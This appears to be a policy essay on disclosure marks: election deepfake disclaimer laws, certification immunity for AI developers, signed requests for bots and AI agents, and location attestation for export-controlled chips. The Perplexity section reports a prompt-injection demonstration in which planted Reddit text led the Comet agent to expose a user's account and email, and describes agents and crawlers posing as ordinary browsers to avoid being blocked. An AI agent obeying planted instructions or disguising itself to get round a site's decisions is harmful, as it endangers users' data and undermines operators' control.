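The legal consequences of leaving off a label depend on the state. Montana's SB 25 uses three kinds of enforcement, according to the R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. A candidate shown in an unlabelled deepfake can ask a court to stop its distribution. The state's election regulator can fine a first offender up to $500, and repeat offenders may face prosecution.

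Suppose a campaign spends $20,000 on showing an AI-generated attack advert and expects the disclaimer to reduce its value by a tenth, or $2,000. If the only penalty for omitting the disclaimer were a $500 fine, the campaign would rather pay it, even if the fine were certain. But suppose there is a one-in-four chance that a court fines the campaign and also stops the advert halfway through its run, losing it $10,000 of advertising. The expected loss is then $2,625, including $125 for the fine, so the campaign would keep the disclaimer.

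The court order therefore matters much more than the fine, but it becomes less useful as election day approaches. If the campaign releases the advert on the final weekend, a judge may not act before people vote. Repeat offenders still risk prosecution, but a campaign that exists for only one election may never reoffend.

If the disclaimer hurts the campaign enough, the campaign may prefer not to use AI at all. The safe harbour then works much like a ban, at least for campaigns that expect to be caught if they omit the disclaimer.

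Professional norms also help keep the label on. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports a survey of consultants on adverts made entirely with AI. Among Republican consultants, 68% thought such adverts were ethical with disclosure and 20% without it. The figures were 56% and 11% for Democrats, and 41% and 6% for nonpartisan consultants.

### What the courts struck down

Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024, two weeks after Kohls sued. He found that a label of the required size would fill the whole screen in this case and many others. His final ruling, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), struck down the law the following August. He wrote that the law "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", as quoted in the Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025).

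Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. But a law that restricts political speech must usually also be the least restrictive way to serve that interest, and he decided that AB 2839 was not, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025). He objected to the safe harbour as well as the ban, because the label forced satirists to say something they didn't want to say.

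Earlier that month, he had rejected a companion law, AB 2655, which required large online platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. The court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for most of what their users post. Section 230 is therefore an obstacle to state rules for platforms, but not to rules for the campaigns that make the adverts.

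These rulings have limited reach. A federal district court's decision does not bind courts in other states. Kohls's case also did not concern AB 2355, the disclaimer rule for political committees. The Supreme Court has long allowed laws that make political advertisers state who paid for an advert, most notably in *Citizens United* in 2010, and a state could argue that a short AI disclaimer on paid adverts is similar. Candidates can also still sue for defamation.

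Mendez's objection to the size of the label will be harder to avoid. California made the label large so that viewers would notice it, and its size was one reason the law failed in court. A smaller label may survive a legal challenge, but viewers may miss it. The AAPC Foundation's *Disclosed but Not Understood* (2026), which describes the consultants' study, notes that voters sometimes don't see the disclaimers at all.

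A court also struck down Hawaii's law on free speech grounds, and the state has since banned deepfakes in adverts unless the person shown consents. A campaign can add a disclaimer to an attack advert without anyone's permission, but it is unlikely to get its opponent's consent.

### People the law can't reach

All these laws depend on the state being able to find whoever made the advert. A foreign intelligence service or an anonymous account can expect $q$ to be close to zero, so the label is worth nothing to it however large the penalty. Both are indifferent parties, and they also have a good reason to avoid the label, which would spoil the deception.

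In January 2024, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary, and the caller ID pointed to someone else. Investigators traced the call to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of the criminal charges. In October, US intelligence agencies and the FBI attributed a fake video of someone tearing up ballots in Pennsylvania to Russian operatives, whom no state regulator could fine. The video was staged, so an AI disclaimer rule might not have applied even if an American had made it.

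The 2026 midterms produced many AI adverts and parodies. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake election advertising laws vary state by state* (2026) mentions videos of Spencer Pratt rescuing Los Angeles as Batman, and deepfakes of the Republican congressman Thomas Massie in a "throuple" with two Democratic congresswomen. Disclaimer laws work best when a known campaign or committee pays for such a video. The disclaimer can disappear once other people copy the video, and many of those people will be neither paid advertisers nor easy to identify.

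AB 2839 was meant to solve this by covering everyone who knowingly shared a deceptive video. That extended the law to satirists and ordinary users, who had the strongest free speech objections, and it still could not be enforced against foreign operatives.

Researchers also struggle to check whether advertisers comply. A team at NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics searched Meta's and Google's archives of political adverts for AI labels. They had to look through the adverts by hand for a small grey line reading "digitally created", because the archives' exported data left out the labels (*When it Comes to Understanding AI's Impact on Elections*).

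### A true label on a deceptive advert

In November 2025 the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for the Senate in Georgia, released a video of his opponent, Senator Jon Ossoff. Ossoff appeared to mock farmers and defend a government shutdown, though he had said none of it. The video carried a small on-screen disclaimer about its use of AI, and the campaign planned to make more such videos, according to Intelligibberish's *Deepfakes Flood the 2026 Midterms as Federal Regulators Sit Paralyzed* (2026).

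The disclaimer accurately stated how the campaign had made the video, but not whether Ossoff had said the words. A month earlier, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had released a deepfake of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking a sentence he had actually said to a news outlet. "AI-generated" is an accurate label for both videos, so a viewer who had seen the Schumer video could reasonably assume that Ossoff's words were real too.

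Michigan's label for deepfakes is more informative because it states that the video "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur". But it mentions only manipulation "by technical means", and Brennen told Marketplace that viewers who saw it tended to think of video editing rather than AI. For a voter watching the Ossoff video, knowing that the speech never happened matters more than knowing how the video was made.

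Even a label that people believe may not make a message less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as importing medicines and paying college athletes. Some participants saw the arguments labeled as written by AI, some saw them labeled as written by a human expert, and the rest saw no label. The arguments moved people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the arguments were.

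The experiment can't show how well a clear label would work on the Ossoff video, because a policy argument can be sound whoever wrote it, but a fake recording is worthless as evidence once a viewer knows it is fake. Together with Brennen's results, though, the experiment suggests that a disclaimer may hurt whoever runs an ad more than it weakens the ad's message. If so, a candidate could leave the attack to an outside group, which doesn't need votes.

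A safe harbour can make this problem worse. A campaign that complies with the disclaimer rule can present the advert as lawful, and a regulator who enforces only that rule has no grounds to act against it.

### Certificates that protect AI developers from lawsuits

Some policymakers want to offer AI developers a similar bargain. Dean Ball set out one version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers. A certified developer would be immune from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The private body could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke the rules.

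California's SB 813 began in 2025 with an even broader offer. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), it would have worked like this:

1. The state's attorney general designates private organisations as certifiers, each with its own plan for judging whether an AI product is acceptably safe.
2. A developer volunteers for an audit and receives a certificate for its model or application.
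3. If someone later sues over an injury or damaged property, the certificate is a defence, provided it was in force at the time of the injury. Only intentional misconduct defeats it.

Supporters argued that AI changes too quickly for ordinary agencies to regulate, and that independent experts could update their standards faster. Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a certifier itself, sponsored the bill.

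Business groups and consumer advocates both opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were too vague. Consumer lawyers pointed out that a developer could already show a court that it had followed good safety standards. They argued that following poor standards should not let a developer take away victims' right to sue.

The committee's staff also warned that certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards, as some sellers of website seals did. They noted that the defence covered both the developer of a certified product and the companies that used it. A taxi firm could notice serious faults in its certified self-driving cars, keep them on the road and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian they killed.

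### When the protection outlasts the certificate's accuracy

A model can become more dangerous after its audit, for instance when the developer updates it or users find ways around its safeguards. Opponents of SB 813 noted that the developer would keep its protection even after the certifier had begun to withdraw the certificate.

An authority that is slow to revoke a software certificate can backdate the revocation. But SB 813's defence depended on the certificate's status at the time of the injury, so withdrawing it later would probably not have helped someone who had already been hurt.

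Suppose a certified product develops a fault that causes $1 million of damage a week, and the developer could fix it for $2 million. Under ordinary negligence law, the fix pays for itself in two weeks. If the certificate protects the developer from lawsuits for another ten weeks, the victims bear $10 million of losses, and the developer has no need to hurry to avoid being sued. The developer may also keep quiet about the fault, since it could lose the certificate by reporting it.

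The bill's author agreed to weaken the protection. Under the amended version, courts would presume that a certified developer had taken due care, but a victim could rebut this with evidence. Even so, the bill stalled in 2025.

Ohio's HB 628, introduced that December, tries to address the problem more directly. *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026) explains that the bill protects a developer only against claims about the risks the certifier checked. A victim can defeat the protection by showing that the developer misled the certifier, hid a newly discovered risk or ignored an instruction to fix something, and that this caused the injury.

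But the victim has to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases, and much of the evidence will be in the developer's files. Ordinary carelessness is not on the list of failures that defeat the protection. If the developer and the certifier both overlook a fault they should have noticed, the certificate still protects the developer even though it is wrong. The bill went to a committee in February 2026, according to BillTrack50.

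This risk would be smaller if audits were reliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. A court that treats a certificate as strong evidence of safety may give it more weight than the underlying test justifies.

### What California enacted instead

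Newsom signed a very different version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. It sets up a system for recognising independent auditors but offers no immunity. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit under the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The consumer lawyers had said courts could already do something close to this.

Auditors may take market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, though an auditor may still want repeat business. California has until January 2028 to write the criteria for auditors. OpenAI supported the bill and its companion, AB 1405, which creates a register of auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both because it feared that rules would differ from state to state, according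 to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Developers have less reason to volunteer for an audit under the final law. An audit might persuade a jury or reassure a large customer, but a developer that isn't concerned about either can skip it. However, an outdated audit does much less damage, because a victim can show the court what has changed since the audit.

Other states have also moved cautiously on voluntary certification. Connecticut passed a pilot programme, and Virginia ordered a study of whether to license certifiers. In Illinois, by contrast, the governor signed a law in July requiring the largest AI developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Illinois therefore doesn't need to offer those developers immunity to get them audited.

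## Bots and AI agents that sign their requests

Here the mark is on a request for a web page, its holder is whoever runs the program that sends the request, and the verifier is the website. A legislature can promise protection to anyone who keeps a label, but these holders get no such promise, because the website's owner may use the holder's name to let the program in, charge for access or block it.

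Bots are programs such as search engines' crawlers, crawlers that collect text for training AI, and AI agents that shop for a user. About 23% of requests to the BBC's website come from bots, according to *Web Bot Authentication Use Cases* (Needham and Craig, 2025). *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft published at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, cites figures of about 35% for Wikimedia and over 50% for Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites.

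Website owners have good reasons to want to know which bot is sending a request. Needham and Craig report that some bots send requests fast enough to overwhelm the BBC's smaller servers, and that others present BBC stories to their own users, who rarely click through to the site. The BBC might want to slow down the first kind of bot and charge the second, while still welcoming a search engine that sends it readers.

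### Why a self-declared name is easy to fake

A web request normally includes a line of text called the User-Agent, which names the program that sent it. The sender can write anything there, so a website treats a scraper that calls itself Google's crawler as it would treat Google's, unless it checks further. In the model's terms, the cost of forgery $F$ is almost zero.

Even honest programs identify themselves with other programs' names. Chrome's User-Agent includes the words "Mozilla" and "Safari" because many websites search the User-Agent for a familiar name and switch off features if they don't find one. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* adds that the browser Vivaldi mostly uses Chrome's User-Agent and Brave often does something similar.

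Websites can also check which internet address a request came from. But many bots run on rented cloud servers, where an address may identify the cloud company rather than its customer. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that dedicated addresses are expensive and may come with a bad reputation from a previous owner. A bot could instead use a password, but it would have to set one up with every website it visits.

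### How a signed request works

The IETF set up a working group called Web Bot Auth in October 2025 to develop a better method. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and their draft builds on RFC 9421, an existing standard for signing web messages. Suppose a start-up runs a shopping agent:

1. The start-up creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own website.
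2. Before the agent requests a page from a shop, it lists what it will sign. The list must include the shop's hostname or the page's full address, the time of signing, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. It normally also includes the address where the start-up publishes the key.
3. The agent signs these values with the secret key. It sends the signature, the list and the key's address as headers, which are lines of information attached to the request.
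4. The shop fetches the public key from the start-up's website, or uses a copy it fetched recently.
5. The shop rebuilds the signed values from the request it received, checks that the signature fits them and that it has not expired, and then decides how to treat the agent.

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds a key published at a particular web address. It also lets a website recognise the same agent next time. It doesn't show who runs the agent or whether it is harmless. An operator with a bad reputation can abandon one address and start again at another, and Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. They designed the protocol for honest operators who want websites to recognise them, so it relies on operators having a reason to keep their mark.

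The draft allows an agent to sign only the shop's hostname. Anyone who sees such a request can copy its signature onto a different request to the same shop until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. A careful agent also signs the page and the type of request, and adds a random number that it uses only once, but the number helps only if the shop keeps track of the ones it has seen.

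The draft has no revocation system. If someone steals the start-up's key, the start-up deletes the public key from its website, and shops stop accepting the stolen key when their copies of the public key expire. In the draft's example that takes at most a day, whereas the median delay in revoking abused software certificates was 38 days. The start-up can act this fast because it issues its own mark. For the same reason, nobody else can withdraw a dishonest operator's key, so each website has to block that operator itself.

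### What a bot gains by signing

Meunier and Major let each website decide how to treat signed requests, and several companies have announced benefits for signing. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing "pay per crawl", which lets a website answer a crawler's request with a price and send the page if the crawler agrees to pay. Crawlers have to sign their requests so that Cloudflare knows whom to bill. That October, Amazon's cloud division offered signatures to customers who run agents on its servers, so that the agents would meet fewer of the puzzles websites use to block bots. Visa announced a related scheme the same month to help shops tell genuine shopping agents from malicious bots.

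Meunier and Major acknowledge that most web requests still carry no signature. The working group had planned to submit its technical specification for approval in April 2026, according to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, but Meunier and Major were still revising their draft in August.

As more bots sign their requests, an unsigned request becomes more likely to come from a person, because people don't sign theirs. A bot that still pretends to be a person would therefore look less suspicious. With photographs, by contrast, an unsigned picture becomes more suspicious as more photographers sign. Suppose 35% of a website's requests come from bots. If no bots sign, an unsigned request has a 35% chance of coming from a bot. If 90% of the bots' requests are signed, then 68.5 of every 100 requests are unsigned, and only 3.5 of those, or about 5%, come from bots.

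An agent's operator therefore has to compare how websites treat a signed agent with how they treat a person. Suppose an agent that poses as a person fails in 10% of its purchases because shops detect it. If it signs its requests, it always succeeds at shops that welcome agents and always fails at shops that ban them. An operator who had to use the same policy at every shop would sign only if less than 10% of purchases were at shops that ban agents.

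An operator can have its agent sign requests at shops that accept agents and pose as a person at shops that don't. A shop that blocks every agent that identifies itself will therefore keep out the agents that always sign, but not those that pose as people.

### What Amazon demanded from Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site, according to the court's description in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). When the assistant shops on Amazon, its requests come from the user's computer and use the user's account.

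About a year before it sued Perplexity, Amazon asked the company to stop using agents in its store. Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity also declined to use a User-Agent that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. In passages of the complaint that Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon said agents must identify themselves and accused Perplexity of passing off its agent as a human customer using Chrome. It also argued that Comet put customers' private data at risk and interfered with Amazon's personalised shopping experience.

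Brave, a rival browser company, showed that instructions planted on a Reddit page could make Comet give an attacker access to the user's Perplexity account and email. Educated Guesswork argues that serious bugs in ordinary browsers can do as much damage, and doubts that security alone would have led Amazon to sue.

Amazon also has money at stake, because it sells prominent positions in its search results and an agent can ignore sponsored products. In May 2026 Amazon put its own AI shopping assistant in its search bar (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026). Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition and "bombard" users with adverts (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026).

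### Why Perplexity objected

Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as its user, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. On this view, a customer who may buy batteries may also send an agent to buy them, and the agent doesn't have to identify itself.

Perplexity also had reason to expect that Amazon would use the name to block Comet. In the month of the lawsuit, Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had banned two more of OpenAI's bots by name, including the one that fetches live information for ChatGPT's users. Amazon did this in its robots.txt file, where a website lists which bots may visit. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that such rules are not legally binding and that bots can ignore them.

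Perplexity can't fully justify using Chrome's name by pointing out that other browsers do too. Vivaldi and Brave use it largely to stop websites from sending them pages with missing features, but Perplexity knew that Amazon objected to its agent in particular and still refused to make the agent recognisable.

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amazon's spokesperson as saying that such services should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". That rule is reasonable for a company that wants to build a business on another company's shop, but less convincing for software that a customer runs in her own browser, since shops don't normally decide whether she may bring a friend to help. Amazon's statement also confirms that it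 wants agents to identify themselves so that it can refuse them, and an agent has little to gain from identifying itself on those terms.

### What the courts have decided

In March 2026 a federal district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The court found that Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, the assistant needed Amazon's permission even if users had given theirs. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order about a week later.

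On August 4 the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and held that it was the users who had accessed Amazon's computers, so Perplexity probably had not broken the law. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

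Amazon had argued that the user could not be acting alone, because the assistant stops working without its connection to Perplexity's servers. Educated Guesswork considers this dependence a design detail, because Perplexity could run a less powerful model on the user's computer and Amazon would presumably object just as much. But the blog also points out that a company could send its own commands through its users' browsers, so a request coming from the user's computer doesn't prove that the user directed it.

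The judges ruled only on this one question under the hacking laws. They didn't give agents a general right to shop anonymously, and they wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, who runs the blog where McCarthy's article appeared, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. Customers may therefore bear the legal risk when an agent's maker chooses to leave out the mark.

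Amazon tried again to have the assistant banned, and on September 10 the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin reports that Amazon returned to the district court on September 21 with an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

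The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant couldn't see users' passwords. Amazon blocked Muse even though Muse declared no name, so an agent that leaves out the mark may still fail to get in. Declaring a name would not have helped Muse either, because Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse altogether.

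Amazon could give agents a reason to sign their requests by admitting those that met conditions such as a speed limit or a ban on storing passwords. The signatures would also make it easier for Amazon to investigate when an agent went wrong.

### Crawlers accused of disguising themselves

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Cloudflare had created new websites that no search engine had indexed and had told all bots to stay out. When it asked Perplexity's service about these sites, it got detailed answers. Cloudflare wrote that after a site blocked Perplexity's named crawlers, the site received requests labeled as coming from Chrome on a Mac, sent from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

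Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with traffic from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that Perplexity used only occasionally. It also argued that an assistant is not a crawler if it fetches pages in response to users' questions instead of collecting them in advance. Fetching pages on request could explain how Perplexity's assistant answered questions about the test sites, but not why it would need to pass as an ordinary browser.

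Signatures would have settled only part of this dispute. If Cloudflare had found Perplexity's signature on the requests, Perplexity could hardly have denied sending them. But a company can't use signatures to prove that it didn't send an unsigned request, so an honest company that signs everything can still be falsely accused.

Some businesses depend on going unrecognised. Google and Reddit are suing SerpApi, which sells data scraped from search engines. According to Educated Guesswork's account of the complaints, SerpApi advised customers to send fake User-Agents and switch addresses so that their requests looked like those of ordinary users. SerpApi has said it supplies only information anyone can see in a browser without logging in. A signature would make SerpApi's requests easier to block, so SerpApi has no reason to add one unless a website offers it access it couldn't otherwise get.

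### Whether signing creates gatekeepers

No authority has to approve a key. A student who writes her own agent can publish a key on her website and start signing its requests. But a shop can learn from the signature only that the same unknown agent has returned, and a cautious shop may admit only agents it has heard of.

The working group left reputation out of its scope, so somebody else will have to decide which signed agents deserve trust. Companies that filter traffic for many websites are well placed to do this, and Cloudflare already keeps a list of verified bots. If 10,000 shops rely on the same list, one rejection shuts the student out of all of them. The company that keeps the list might also sell agents that compete with hers, or take a share of crawler fees.

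The IETF working group's *DRAFT Charter* stated that the design should not introduce "any new 'choke points'" and that barriers facing new bots needed attention. The approved charter is milder, stating that the group should take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and address the effects on the openness of the web.

Defenders of signing can reply that the current system favours large companies even more. A start-up may not be able to afford its own block of internet addresses, but it can easily publish a key. This is a good argument about the cost of having an identity, but the student still has the harder problem of getting websites to trust hers.

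Websites might also begin to refuse unsigned requests. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender and that their draft gives websites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. A website that refused all unsigned requests would turn away its human visitors. To avoid this, it would need people's browsers to prove what software they were running.

That would make it much harder for an agent to pass as a person using Chrome, but Educated Guesswork warns that it would also let websites stop people from using the software they choose. A website could then shut out ad blockers as well as shopping agents. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) in a brief supporting Perplexity's appeal.

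The draft on anonymous bot authentication would let bots authenticate themselves without giving a name. A shop that couldn't tell whose agent was making a request would find it harder to exclude only its competitors' agents, though it could still refuse all agents. The shop would also find it harder to hold an operator responsible for damage. The draft is at an early stage and carries a warning that it has not yet had significant security analysis.

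Websites can reduce the problem without anonymity by letting unknown agents earn trust. A shop might allow any new signed agent ten requests a minute and raise the limit to 100 after a month without trouble. The student could then start without anyone's approval, and she would have a reason to keep signing under the same address, because a new address would return her to the limit of ten.

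## Location attestation for export-controlled AI chips

A website can persuade some bots to sign their requests by letting signed bots in. The US government has much less to offer a company in China that runs smuggled AI chips, because the company already has the chips it wants.

The mark here is an *attestation*, a signed statement by a device, company or authority that something is true of an item. The chip would sign evidence of its location. The holder is whoever has the chip, and the issuer is the manufacturer, which builds in the signing key. The verifier could be the manufacturer, an auditor or the government.

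### Why the United States restricts these chips

Developers need thousands of advanced chips to train the most capable AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of such chips to China, mainly to slow the development of AI that could help China's military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences and enforces the rules. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) says BIS struggles to do so with a small budget and outdated technology.

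US export limits on AI chips change often. In early December 2026, the government still allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, while Congress was preparing to ban sales of the newer Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

### How much smuggling there is

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide that nobody can say with much confidence whether enforcement is improving.

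Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling restricted H100 chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, but on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Prosecutors have brought several chip-smuggling cases. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company.

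In 2026 prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Wccftech's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce Chip Security Act* puts the value of the hardware at $2.5 billion. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China when inspectors came. The conspirators allegedly showed the inspectors non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one conspirator allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

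Smugglers have allegedly removed genuine labels in one case to get chips out of the country unnoticed, and forged labels in another because the company that had bought the servers needed to look lawful.

### What a smuggler gives up

Nvidia has said that it provides service and support only for authorised products. A company that runs smuggled chips therefore loses the warranty, but that costs it surprisingly little. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. If a chip costs $30,000, the expected cost of replacing it without a warranty is

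$$0.0045 \times \$30{,}000 = \$135 \text{ a year.}$$

Smuggled chips may fail more often because of rough handling, but even ten times that rate would cost only $1,350 a year.

The other losses are also limited. Reuters reported in July 2025 that around a dozen small Chinese firms specialised in repairing restricted Nvidia chips, so an owner can buy some of the missing support locally. Software updates are hard to withhold because any authorised customer could pass on a copy. A smuggled chip should be worth less on the world market, where buyers expect a warranty and a clean record, but it may sell for more than the official price in China, where buyers have few lawful ways to get one.

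The final owner in China therefore gets little benefit $B$ from lawful status and is close to the model's indifferent party. For that owner, the cost $C$ of an honest location report is very high, because the report would reveal the crime. But the front company that bought the chips wants to buy more next year, so it has a strong reason to appear to have kept them.

### How a chip could show where it is

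Advanced AI chips already contain a unique secret key for proving their identity. A server at a known place, which engineers call a landmark, could use that key to check a chip's location:

1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's record of the chip's public key.
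4. It converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number stops anyone from preparing a reply in advance. Without the chip's key, a computer near the landmark can't answer for the chip. It would have to forward the number to the chip and wait for the reply.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after a time $t$, the signal has made the journey twice, so the distance $d$ satisfies

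$$d \le \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Suppose a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, says it has a certain chip, and a landmark in nearby Singapore gets the chip's reply in 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most $300 \times 4/2 = 600$ kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. It would really take 26 or more, because light in ordinary optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its full speed. The chip can't be in Shenzhen.

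A slow reply is much less informative. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away, far enough to be in Shenzhen, but it could also be in Johor on a congested network. The owner can always add delay, for instance by sending the reply on a detour. A landmark can therefore confirm that a chip is nearby, but can't prove that it is far away.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could also shorten the delay with private high-speed lines. This would make a chip seem closer than it is if the landmark estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but not if it applies the speed-of-light limit. The speed-of-light limit is safer but less precise, so chips that haven't been smuggled may need a nearby landmark to confirm their location.

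Several landmarks can narrow down the location, because the chip must be within the permitted distance of each. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that high accuracy matters most for chips near the border of a restricted country. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is easily enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not whether it is in Singapore or the Malaysian city across the strait.

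The system would be cheap for the industry. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip's software would cost under $1 million and running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher annual figure is about the price of 420 chips at $30,000 each.

But a chip can reply only after someone installs it and connects it to a network. If a smuggler diverts a crate from a warehouse, this system gives no sign of it until the expected replies fail to arrive.

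### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia has built something similar into Fleet Intelligence, a free service introduced in 2025. A small program on the server sends Nvidia data about the chips, and Nvidia's attestation service confirms their identity. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the service uses these data and the communication delay to assess whether the chips are where they should be.

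At first, owners could choose whether to install the program. They had reasons to do so unrelated to smuggling, because it monitors the chips' health. Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* adds that the program finds servers with mismatched software, which can cause failures that are hard to trace. An honest data centre might therefore keep it running even if no regulator asked for it.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but gave no start date. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners. This falls between a voluntary and a compulsory design, since a company can refuse but will lose commercial benefits.

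The service covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than the median estimate of the number smuggled in 2024 alone. According to Saturn Cloud, it can attest only Blackwell chips and the later Vera Rubin generation. The H100s on sale in Shenzhen belong to the older Hopper generation, although Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary location check has worked on an H100 prototype.

### The Chip Security Act

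Some members of Congress want to require such checks. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In July, Senate leaders planned to include it in the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office.

On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Congress had not yet voted on the final package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for more than 50 years.

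The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must allow reliable checks of whether someone has diverted a chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that replies to a landmark are only one way to comply. The department could accept periodic inspections or inventories instead, so the act might not lead to chips attesting their own location.

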